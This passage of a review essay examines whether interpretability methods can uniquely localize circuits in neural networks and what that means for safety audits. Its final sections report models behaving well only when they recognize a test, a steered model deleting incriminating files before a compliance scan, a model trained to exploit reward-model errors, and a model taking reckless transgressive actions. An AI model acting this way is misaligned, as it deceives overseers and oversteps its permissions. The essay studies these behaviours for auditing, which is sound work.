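- the possible inputs can be listed (as all finite texts can);
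- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room to compute the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Then for any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map gives a perfect score. This is roughly because a sufficiently flexible map can determine the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variable, and store it in a coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map produces an activation that leads to the predicted answer. Since the map does the computation, the network only has to preserve the input and respond to the result.

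The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be found from limited data, and in practice finding one can be hard. On a task about whether pairs of items are equal, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% with every map tried. The theorem also assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the random Pythia models. The experiments include those models and score the maps on held-out examples, so the maps had not merely memorized the training set.

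Flexible maps can also remove evidence about where a variable is located. On the equality task, linear maps worked considerably less well in the third layer of a small trained network, which suggests that the relevant variables are easier to find earlier. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

Linear maps distinguished trained from random networks on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect score only once the model had learned the task. But this test assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be allowed to be.

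### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the higher score.
- Independence: after removal of the circuit, the remaining network's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's.
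- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

These tests covered six circuits. Of the four discovered circuits, the induction and docstring circuits come from small transformers, and the other two come from GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
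|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next Python argument) | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |

The failures in GPT-2 are less serious than they look. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails. If the model's logit difference is always 4, a circuit whose logit difference alternates between 1 and 7 passes, although it matches the model badly. A pass on equivalence or independence also means only that the data didn't reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss one.

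They also ran two easier tests against random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges, which is strong evidence that they are not arbitrary subsets. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But for IOI and Greater-Than, replacing only the circuit's activations with corrupted ones did more damage than replacing the whole model's. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore an unreliable measure of how much of the mechanism it contains.

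In the minimality tests, about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges could be removed without much effect on faithfulness.

### How MIB scores localization

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025), compares discovery methods instead of individual circuits. It includes IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method supplies circuits $C_k$ of ten sizes, where $k$ is the fraction of the model's edges and ranges from 0.001 to 1. The benchmark calculates each circuit's faithfulness and then the average distance from perfect faithfulness over all sizes, called CMD:

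$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. Subtracting the empty circuit's score removes whatever the ablated activations contribute by themselves. A CMD of 0 is best. A second score, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and it is higher for circuits that improve performance than for those that also reproduce the model's weaknesses.

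Suppose a method's faithfulness rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to 10% of the edges, then stays at 1. Its CMD is 0.05. If faithfulness instead reaches 1 at 1% of the edges, the CMD is 0.005, and at 0.1% it is 0.0005. These last two values are nearly indistinguishable in a table with two decimal places, though one circuit is ten times larger than the other. CMD is therefore good at exposing poor methods but rather insensitive to differences among very small circuits, which most localization claims are about.

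For the planted IOI network, where the right edges are known, the benchmark uses AUROC. These are some of the baseline results in the paper:

| Method | Planted IOI circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | IOI in GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
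| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

EAP-IG over inputs had the best average across all tasks and both scores. In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues reported that a variant of EAP-IG still ranked first.

Patching each edge separately measures exactly the effects that EAP estimates. It was the best method for GPT-2 but did worse than chance on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it is slow and so was run on fewer examples, and because the effects of single edges don't predict the effects of groups. Success on a real model therefore didn't guarantee recovery of a known circuit. Even the best method on the planted circuit was well short of perfect.

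The five methods other than random scoring are also almost tied on GPT-2. CMD does not measure whether they chose the same edges, and even accurate circuits can differ greatly. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits both have perfect accuracy but only 4% overlap.

### Rewarding the smallest circuit

The whole network is always perfectly faithful, so benchmarks have to reward small circuits. The objection is that this treats the smallest faithful circuit as the answer, when there may be several or the true answer may be larger.

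Suppose again that heads $a$ and $b$ are each sufficient for a behavior. Circuit {a} passes Shi and colleagues' equivalence test but fails independence, because $b$ still produces the behavior after $a$ is removed. Circuit {a, b} passes independence but fails minimality, because removing either head leaves the behavior intact. No circuit passes all three tests. The tests would correctly find a flaw in each candidate, but the mistake is to expect one circuit to be minimal and also contain everything relevant.

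If the network also has a head $c$ that supplies a signal both $a$ and $b$ need, the circuit {c, a} passes all three tests. It reproduces the behavior, removing it destroys the behavior, and neither of its heads can be dropped. The circuit {c, b} also passes, so a circuit can pass every test without being the only one that does. This may be roughly the situation in GPT-2, where very different IOI circuits share a few essential edges.

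Favoring small circuits can also mean choosing the less informative description. If one pathway uses three edges and another uses ten, the first scores better on the benchmark even if the model relies mostly on the second. A method that adds both pathways together needs more edges to reach full faithfulness than one that leaves out the backup, so it scores worse even though it describes more of the mechanism.

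Size is still a reasonable way to compare methods, and a small sufficient circuit can be useful even if it isn't unique. But researchers need different experiments to decide between rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that if at least one explanation predicts every result exactly, adding new kinds of intervention can shrink but never enlarge the set of explanations that do so. MIB's circuit scores use one kind of intervention, ablating everything outside the circuit.

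### Trained models without an answer key

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on such simple networks won't give faithful results on large ones. This inference is mostly reasonable, apart from the problem with small slopes. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence about large networks than failure is, because each planted network does only one task and its training discourages computation outside the chosen circuit.

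GPT-2 had no such training. In the planted IOI network, replacing a component's activation with its value on another prompt typically changed the answer 99% of the time if the component was in the circuit, and almost never if it wasn't. In GPT-2 small, replacement changed the answer an average of 2.8% of the time for components in the published IOI circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, and some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. These averages exclude the first MLP block, which the published circuit doesn't classify and whose replacement nearly always changed the answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the mechanism in GPT-2 may be more spread out or more redundant. The planted networks therefore lack much of what makes localization ambiguous in real ones.

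If a method scores much better on a trained model than on random versions of it, the result depends on something the model learned. This comparison would rule out many false discoveries, but it doesn't distinguish {a} from {b}, since both exist only because of training.

A more relevant control would use a network with two planted mechanisms that can each handle the same input, and test whether a method reports both. Bayat Makou and colleagues' positive control also had two mechanisms, but they handled different inputs. Tracr could probably produce a network for this harder test, since a programmer can write the same step twice.

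## Assumptions that select one circuit

When several circuits pass the same tests, a researcher who reports only one must choose it for another reason, such as its small size or stability. That reason acts as a regularization prior, an added assumption that selects one solution. In the Tikhonov example, such an assumption gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. So even if a rule reliably picks one circuit, researchers need a separate reason to think that circuit is the right one.

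### The smallest circuit

Most discovery methods favor small circuits, which researchers generally consider easier to interpret, as Hadad and colleagues note. But ordinary training rewards a network for accurate predictions and doesn't directly reward it for using few components, so ease of interpretation is no evidence that the network relies on a small circuit.

The smallest circuit may not be unique either. Two interchangeable heads produce a tie, and ties can also occur when no single component is sufficient. Suppose a network outputs the XOR of four components, three of which copy $x_1$ while the fourth computes the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Two of the copies cancel each other, and the third cancels the $x_1$ in the fourth component, so the output is $x_2$. No single component equals $x_2$, but the XOR of the fourth component and any one copy does, so three circuits tie for smallest.

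Near-ties are a bigger problem in practice, because most methods trade size against accuracy, and nothing in the network determines how to weigh the two. The three-edge IOI circuit that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 is wrong on 13.3% of prompts. Suppose an 11-edge circuit is wrong on 9%. If each edge counts as one percentage point of error, the three-edge circuit has the lower total, 16.3 against 20. If each edge counts as a tenth of a point, the 11-edge circuit has the lower total, 10.1 against 13.6.

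Compressed sensing gives conditions under which the sparsest solution is the true one, but circuits don't automatically meet them. For example, two heads that write the same vector into the residual stream don't produce the clearly different measurements that the guarantees require, and the investigator can't choose what the heads write. The standard guarantees also assume linear measurements, but running a small circuit alone is a large, nonlinear change to the network. They also assume that the true solution is sparse, which is what the investigator wants to find out.

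Preferring simple descriptions can even produce a circuit with the wrong number of steps. A cross-layer transcoder replaces a model's MLP blocks with sparsely active learned features, each of which can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this method on a Boolean network with a known mechanism. The transcoders could rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, which matched the network's behavior but not its structure.

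### Matching the whole output distribution

Another way to narrow the choice is to demand more of the circuit's output. Edge Pruning normally trains a circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit, respectively, assign to token $t$. The divergence is zero only if these probabilities are equal for every token. Chen and colleagues compared this loss with a task loss, which rewards the circuit only for favoring the right answer.

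A circuit can do well on one loss and badly on the other. Suppose the full model gives the right name a probability of 70%, the word "the" 20%, and everything else 10%, while a circuit gives them 97%, 1% and 2%. The circuit's task loss, the negative logarithm of the right name's probability, is 0.03, which is better than the full model's 0.36. But its KL divergence is 0.53 (counting everything else as one token), because it gives "the" much less probability than the full model does.

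Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times with each loss:

| Task and loss | Lowest Jaccard index between runs | Average edges | Edges in every run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, task loss | 0.064 | 320 | 35 | 98.65% |
| IOI, KL | 0.340 | 499 | 226 | 96.95% |
| Docstring, task loss | 0.109 | 1,749 | 329 | 99.75% |
| Docstring, KL | 0.344 | 3,428 | 1,570 | 88.25% |

With the KL loss, about 45% of an average IOI circuit appeared in every run, compared with 11% for the task loss. The KL circuits are larger, but that doesn't explain the difference, since two random circuits of 499 edges would have a Jaccard index below 0.01. Differences in size between runs might explain part of it. A 41-edge circuit entirely inside a 640-edge one would also have an index of 0.064, and the averages in the table don't rule out such a pair.

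The KL loss adds measurements to the inverse problem. A circuit has to reproduce thousands of probabilities per prompt instead of one comparison, so fewer circuits fit. The KL loss could also find the real mechanism more reliably, because the network produces the whole distribution. A circuit trained only on the answer can leave out parts that work against that answer, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads, and then outperform the model it is supposed to explain.

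Chen and colleagues suspect instead that the KL loss retains edges that preserve the model's general output but have little to do with the task. The accuracy figures support this. On the docstring task, the KL circuits had twice as many edges but got only 88% right, compared with almost 100% for the others. It seems likely that using the KL loss amounts to asking what produces the model's predictions on these prompts, which is a broader question than what makes the model choose one name over the other and has a more stable answer.

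One could test this by ablating, in the full model, the edges that appear in every KL circuit but in few task-loss circuits. If the logit difference between the names barely moved while other probabilities changed, those edges would matter only to the broader question of how the model produces its output distribution. If two heads are interchangeable because they write the same vector, even a perfect match to that distribution would not determine which one belongs in the circuit.

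### Stability when the examples change

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) prefers components that a search keeps finding when the examples change. The procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the discovery method on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments) and record how often each component or edge ends up in the circuit.
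4. Certify it as "in" if its share of the runs is above a threshold $\tau$, and as "out" if the share of runs without it is above $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified circuit consists of everything labeled "in". In practice the procedure only estimates each share, so it also requires enough evidence that the true share is above the threshold.

The certificate holds for a number of edits, $r$, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

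$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the fraction is log 0.6 / log 0.9, or 4.85, so the certificate covers four edits.

The formula follows from a limit on how much $r$ edits can change the vote. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, the random deletion removes every edited example, leaving the same data as if there had been no edits. So the edits can lower a component's share by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, this limit is 0.344 for four edits, so a share of 0.9 can't fall below 0.556. Five edits could bring it down to 0.490, below half.

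According to the paper's theorem, a certified component keeps its status after $r$ edits, but the proof shows only that the component can't go from "in" to "out". A share of 0.556 is still a majority, which prevents that switch, but it is below the threshold of 0.9, so the rule could abstain on the edited dataset and drop the component from the circuit.

The main vision tests used the image classifier ResNet-101, with a separate circuit for each of 100 classes, such as crocodiles. Each class had 50 images, and the certificate covered one edit. On ordinary photographs, the certified circuits classified 95% of the images correctly, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits from the same discovery method, and were about half the size. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that fool image classifiers, the certified circuits got 94% right and the uncertified ones 60%.

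The full network got only 7% of those photographs right. The certified circuits therefore disagreed with the network on at least 87% of them, so they can't be faithful accounts of how it handles those photographs. The test also uses only images from the circuit's own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score on crocodiles. The results suggest that certification removes components that favor other classes, which is useful if the aim is to detect one class better.

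In GPT-2 small, certified and uncertified circuits both reached 100% accuracy on ordinary test prompts for all three tasks. The certified circuits were smaller, with 12.9% of the graph's edges compared with 30% for IOI, and 1% compared with 4% for Greater-Than. The certified IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges, several times as many as the IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found, though the two studies used different settings.

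The certificates for GPT-2 covered 9 edits for IOI, 42 for a harder version of IOI and 50 for Greater-Than. The last two figures are less impressive than they look because they come from a deletion probability of 0.99 and datasets of 100 prompts. At those settings, a random sample contains one prompt on average and is empty 37% of the time. An empty sample gives no information about which edges matter, so these certificates depend on how the procedure handles empty samples. In the vision tests, large certificates worsened the circuits with 50 images per class, but not with 1,000.

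The procedure tends to return nearly the same circuit each time. Across 40 runs with different random deletions, the circuits for an image class had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. But a certificate applies only to the discovery method and ablation that produced it. EAP-IG, which supplied the GPT-2 circuits, approximates the effects of edges. If the approximation has the same error for an edge on every sample, the vote will not correct it.

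A vote can also hide redundancy. When two heads are interchangeable and the search tries removing them in a fixed order, the procedure certifies one as "in" and the other as "out". If the search tries them in random order, each head gets about half of the votes and the procedure abstains on both. The certified circuit then contains neither head and doesn't work, although every run found a circuit that did. Abstentions can therefore indicate redundancy as well as noise.

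### Proofs over a range of inputs

Hadad and colleagues require their verified circuits to match the network throughout a region around each sampled input, not only at the sample. To check this, their software joins the circuit and the full network into a single network that feeds both the same input. A verification program then determines whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$.

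They compared this with a search that tests only sampled inputs. The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters (the pattern detectors in image networks) for the rest:

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
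| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled searches took less than a second. Verified circuits needed only slightly more components, so most sampled circuits were missing a few that mattered. Verification is a better reason to trust a circuit than small size, because a network's real mechanism should still work when a pixel changes imperceptibly.

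The same approach can reduce dependence on a single replacement value. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to work for all activations that the components outside it take on a region of inputs, instead of setting those components to zero or to an average. Only 33 to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test. The verified circuits were about the same size, and on MNIST they were smaller.

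Demanding both kinds of robustness can also help the search. Under zero ablation, adding a component to a working circuit may break it, so a search that removes one component at a time can stop at a circuit that still contains a smaller working one. If a circuit works for every value the components outside it might take, adding one of them doesn't break it, because the added component takes a value the test already covered. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on these values, a one-at-a-time search then always ends at a circuit with no smaller working circuit inside it.

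This can change which circuit is correct. In their six-component XOR network, {v₁} works when everything outside the circuit is set to zero, and so do pairs such as {v₂, v₄}. If v₂ to v₅ can instead take any combination of 0s and 1s when they are outside the circuit, {v₁} and the pairs all fail, and the only minimal circuit that passes is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. Four of its components cancel out whenever the network runs normally. Like the KL loss, the stricter requirement gives a more definite answer because it tests more than the original behavior.

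Hadad and colleagues can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. They look for small sets of components whose removal always breaks the behavior. Any working circuit must include at least one component from each set, which gives a minimum size, and some of their circuits are exactly that size. Another circuit of the same size could still exist. The verification software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so nobody has certified a language model's circuits this way.

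### Training networks to have few connections

If ordinary networks aren't sparse, researchers can train ones that are. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers that complete Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

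They then searched for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. At the same level of task performance, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary dense models that predict code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Replacing all activations outside the circuits with their averages preserved performance, and ablating the circuits severely reduced it.

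The strongest evidence is that one model's circuit correctly predicted a failure, which the search for the circuit had not required it to do. To choose between closing one list and closing two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability.

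These circuits contain some redundancy. In the bracket circuit, Gao and colleagues removed some duplicate components by hand and rescaled the remaining ones to compensate. They probably lost nothing important, but they themselves chose which duplicate to keep. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models.

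Even a perfect account of a sparse model would describe a different network from the one people use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example, about when a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These tests suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but they don't show that the dense model has a similarly small circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many individual weights in sparse transformers have an understandable role, but that the same is not true of dense ones.

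### Small circuits that do something else

Drori replicated much of this work in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), using two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, but the search could also find circuits for things the models don't do. Drori invented a nonsense task in which a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods," should continue with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. A circuit of about 30 components did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 components for the sensible version, which uses "he" and "she". Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the model predict its training text, so a small, accurate circuit is weak evidence that training produced a mechanism for the task.

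Part of the explanation is layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose that in the full model the stream has length 10 and extends 2 in the direction of the right answer. In a small circuit, it might have length 1 and extend 0.5 in that direction. The circuit supplies only a quarter of the original signal, but after rescaling, the signal is 2.5 times as strong as in the full model. When Drori held the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits that reached the same performance were much larger.

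Another of Drori's experiments shows how the choice of prompts can mislead the search. The task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". In the prompts used for the search, the two people always had different genders. A circuit could therefore determine the pronoun from the first person's gender or from the opposite of the second person's. These rules fit the prompts equally well but give different pronouns when both people have the same gender.

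Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that performed well enough. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender. The full model gave that pronoun 81% on average, so the model wasn't relying only on the second person's gender. Adding same-gender prompts to the search would rule out these circuits, so the ambiguity comes from too little evidence rather than from two mechanisms in the model.

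Drori concludes that the problem comes from the search, not from sparse training. He also replaced ablated activations with zeros, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more components for the task of choosing between "he" and "she". Both experiments suggest that a search for the smallest circuit can select one that works differently from the model itself.

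### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition is a way to look for sparsity in an ordinary network without retraining it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the idea of rewriting the network's weights as a sum of simple pieces, so that describing what the network uses on any one input takes as little information as possible. This is a version of the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down.

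Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version called VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each piece is the product of two vectors, and the pieces of a weight matrix $W$ approximately add up to it:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^T$$

VPD's training penalizes the number of pieces the model needs on each input. It also requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the other pieces is removed, fully or partly. There are too many combinations to test, so a second optimization, the adversary, searches for the ones that change the output most. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, so a search for the smallest circuit would discard them. VPD has to count both as needed, because removing only one changes the output.

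The resulting description is fairly sparse. The model has about 10,000 pieces in use and needs an average of 205 of them at each token position. But when only the needed pieces are run, the model is only about as good as the original was after 8 to 12% of its training. The adversary can also still find damaging combinations if it searches long enough, so some of the supposedly unneeded pieces matter.

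The answer can depend heavily on the rule. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest pieces that predict "her", they found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. Some of these carry forward, from one word to the next, the information that a princess is female, and the others respond to the verb "lost". But when the adversary could restore any of the pieces left out, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary needed 150 pieces, and the probability in the worst case was 0.443.

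The six pieces correspond almost exactly to the strongest pathways among the 150, so they summarize what favors "her" reasonably well. But Bushnaq and colleagues say the pieces leave out the parts that suppress other predictions. They suspect that much circuit research has the same problem, because most searches test only one way of removing everything outside the circuit.

The 150 pieces may not be the right circuit either. Without the adversary, they give "her" a probability of 1.000, far above the model's 0.586, because this search also rewarded the correct answer rather than a match to the model's probabilities. An adversary can also make the test too strict by combining small random effects from many unused pieces into an error that would never occur in normal operation. A rule that allows no such errors would include pieces that hardly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general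 answer to how much robustness to require, but they suggest testing against the ablations people expect to perform.

Choosing the circuit with the shortest description still requires deciding how to measure length. Picking one piece out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and picking one out of 10,000 takes about 13.3. A description that uses 10 pieces from the smaller set therefore takes about 100 bits, while one that uses 8 pieces from the larger set takes about 106. The second description uses fewer pieces but more bits, even before adding the bits needed to describe the pieces themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties measure the simplicity of the weights, which is only a proxy for the simplicity of the computation, and that nobody has a principled way to measure how simple a computation is.

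The method's main advantage over sparse training is that its findings are about an ordinary model, so they don't have to transfer from one network to another. The 67-million-parameter model is smaller than GPT-2 small, so it is unknown whether the findings would hold in much larger models.

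## What localization claims in safety audits need to be true

AI companies now publish some evidence about how new models work internally alongside the results of their safety tests. Much of it concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass every test and still misbehave in real use. Auditors therefore try to find the internal representation of "this is a test", suppress it and see what the model does. The conclusions they can draw depend on whether the model has another way to recognize tests.

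### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an audit of this kind. The researchers chose directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent evaluation awareness. Some were sparse-autoencoder features (Hua, *Tim Hua's Shortform*), and others came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. The researchers then inhibited these directions in scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave.

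In one scenario, the model had a chance to delete incriminating files before a compliance scan. It normally refused emphatically. With one direction inhibited, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without any reasoning about the deletion. When the model misbehaves without steering, it usually does reason about what it is doing. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that the intervention may have damaged its reasoning. If its reasoning was damaged, the deletion is poor evidence of how the model acts when it believes a situation is real.

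The effect depended heavily on the scenario. On a 50-prompt test of research sabotage, the unmodified model always said it was in a test and never misbehaved. Inhibition made it mention testing less often, and it misbehaved in one or a few of the 50 trials. This is weak evidence of an effect, because three bad trials would all fall in the same one of two equal groups by chance about a quarter of the time. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in more than 40% of these scenarios. On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, with or without inhibition.

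The results were clearer in longer scenarios, in which another language model acted as the auditor. Inhibiting a feature labeled "Fake or suspicious content", or the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behavior. The strongest effects were significantly larger than those of perturbing random features with the same strength. The model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions and didn't start pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

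Anthropic could not rule out that some of the directions mixed evaluation awareness with ethical behavior, though the contrasting prompts didn't mention good or bad conduct. It was also unclear whether the model is restrained by recognizing a test or by saying that it recognizes one.

The researchers also checked whether the features matter without any intervention, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part of the model's good behavior, by a mechanism it doesn't yet understand. The mechanism need not involve strategic deception, since recognizing a test might just remind the model of its principles.

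### A hidden objective and eighteen neurons

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave auditors a problem with a known answer. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model's behavior generalized to other things it believed reward models favor. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioral attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not.

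Cammarata makes a more specific claim about location in the demonstration behind Yavuz's subset tests. The demonstration appears in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, which argues that researchers can understand most neurons in modern language models directly. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*. Goodfire traced the influences on this answer, found a group of 18 neurons related to the film, and removed them. The model then answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

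As Yavuz points out, the write-up doesn't report how Goodfire removed the neurons, how it chose the size of the group or how smaller subsets behave. Yavuz treats these as open questions because the essay's main argument doesn't depend on this example. The result shows that the 18 neurons influence the answer, but general damage to the model might also produce "Simba", since Yavuz found that small models that fail such two-step questions typically give the intermediate answer. Activations from unrelated riddles would be a better control for this than random neurons.

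Later system cards also report internal evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far had only modest effects on behavior. It also reported that month that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions for a user's benefit, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. A representation of wrongdoing that is active during such an action shows that the information is present, but researchers would have to change the representation to show that it affects the choice.

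### Five claims of increasing strength

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose matching each claim to one of three kinds of causal evidence that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. They illustrate these with refusal:

- Association: a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This shows that the information is there, but not that the layer computes refusal.
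- Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This holds for the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).
- Counterfactual: on one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a particular change would have made the model refuse. This need not be true of any other prompt.

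Erramilli's map of refusal directions in Qwen is evidence of the second kind.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. To make the comparison, they assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to one of the three levels. They attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

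For an audit, it helps to divide claims about location more finely, according to what happens if the model has another route that nobody has found:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | If there is another route |
|---|---|---|
| Changing this part changes the behavior | An intervention with suitable controls | Still true |
| This part is enough | The behavior survives when everything else is ablated | Still true |
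| This part is needed | The behavior disappears when the part is removed | False if the other route bypasses this part |
| This is the only route | The part works and every alternative fails | False |
| No such mechanism exists | A search that would have found one anywhere in the model | False if the route produces the behavior in question |

The Goodfire demonstration supports the first claim but doesn't test the second, since the rest of the model was still running. The third can be true even when several circuits work, as when circuits {c, a} and {c, b} both depend on head $c$. A removal test can establish the third claim for the prompts and ablation used, without a list of every circuit. No experiment on the part itself can establish the last two claims.

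Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual claim, which interventions averaged over many prompts don't establish. This seems too pessimistic for a narrow claim about one prompt. A researcher can rerun the prompt with the part ablated and see whether the output changes, which no one can do with a patient or an economy. Deciding what to hold fixed, the difficulty they identify, is a more serious problem when the claim is about a concept. An auditor can't rerun Sonnet 4.5 "without evaluation awareness" before knowing which changes to the activations would remove it.

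### Removing one of two routes

A hypothetical model can detect a test in two ways. Route A responds to implausible details in the story, and route B responds to the way tests are formatted. Either route is enough on its own. The model always behaves well when it detects a test, and misbehaves 40% of the time when it doesn't.

An auditor finds route A and inhibits it. The model stops saying that the story looks fake, so the auditor assumes that it no longer recognizes tests. But route B still identifies 95% of the test prompts, and the model behaves well on those. It misbehaves on 40% of the remaining 5%, which is 2% of the total. The auditor therefore reports that the model misbehaves 2% of the time when it is unaware of a test, when the real figure is 40%.

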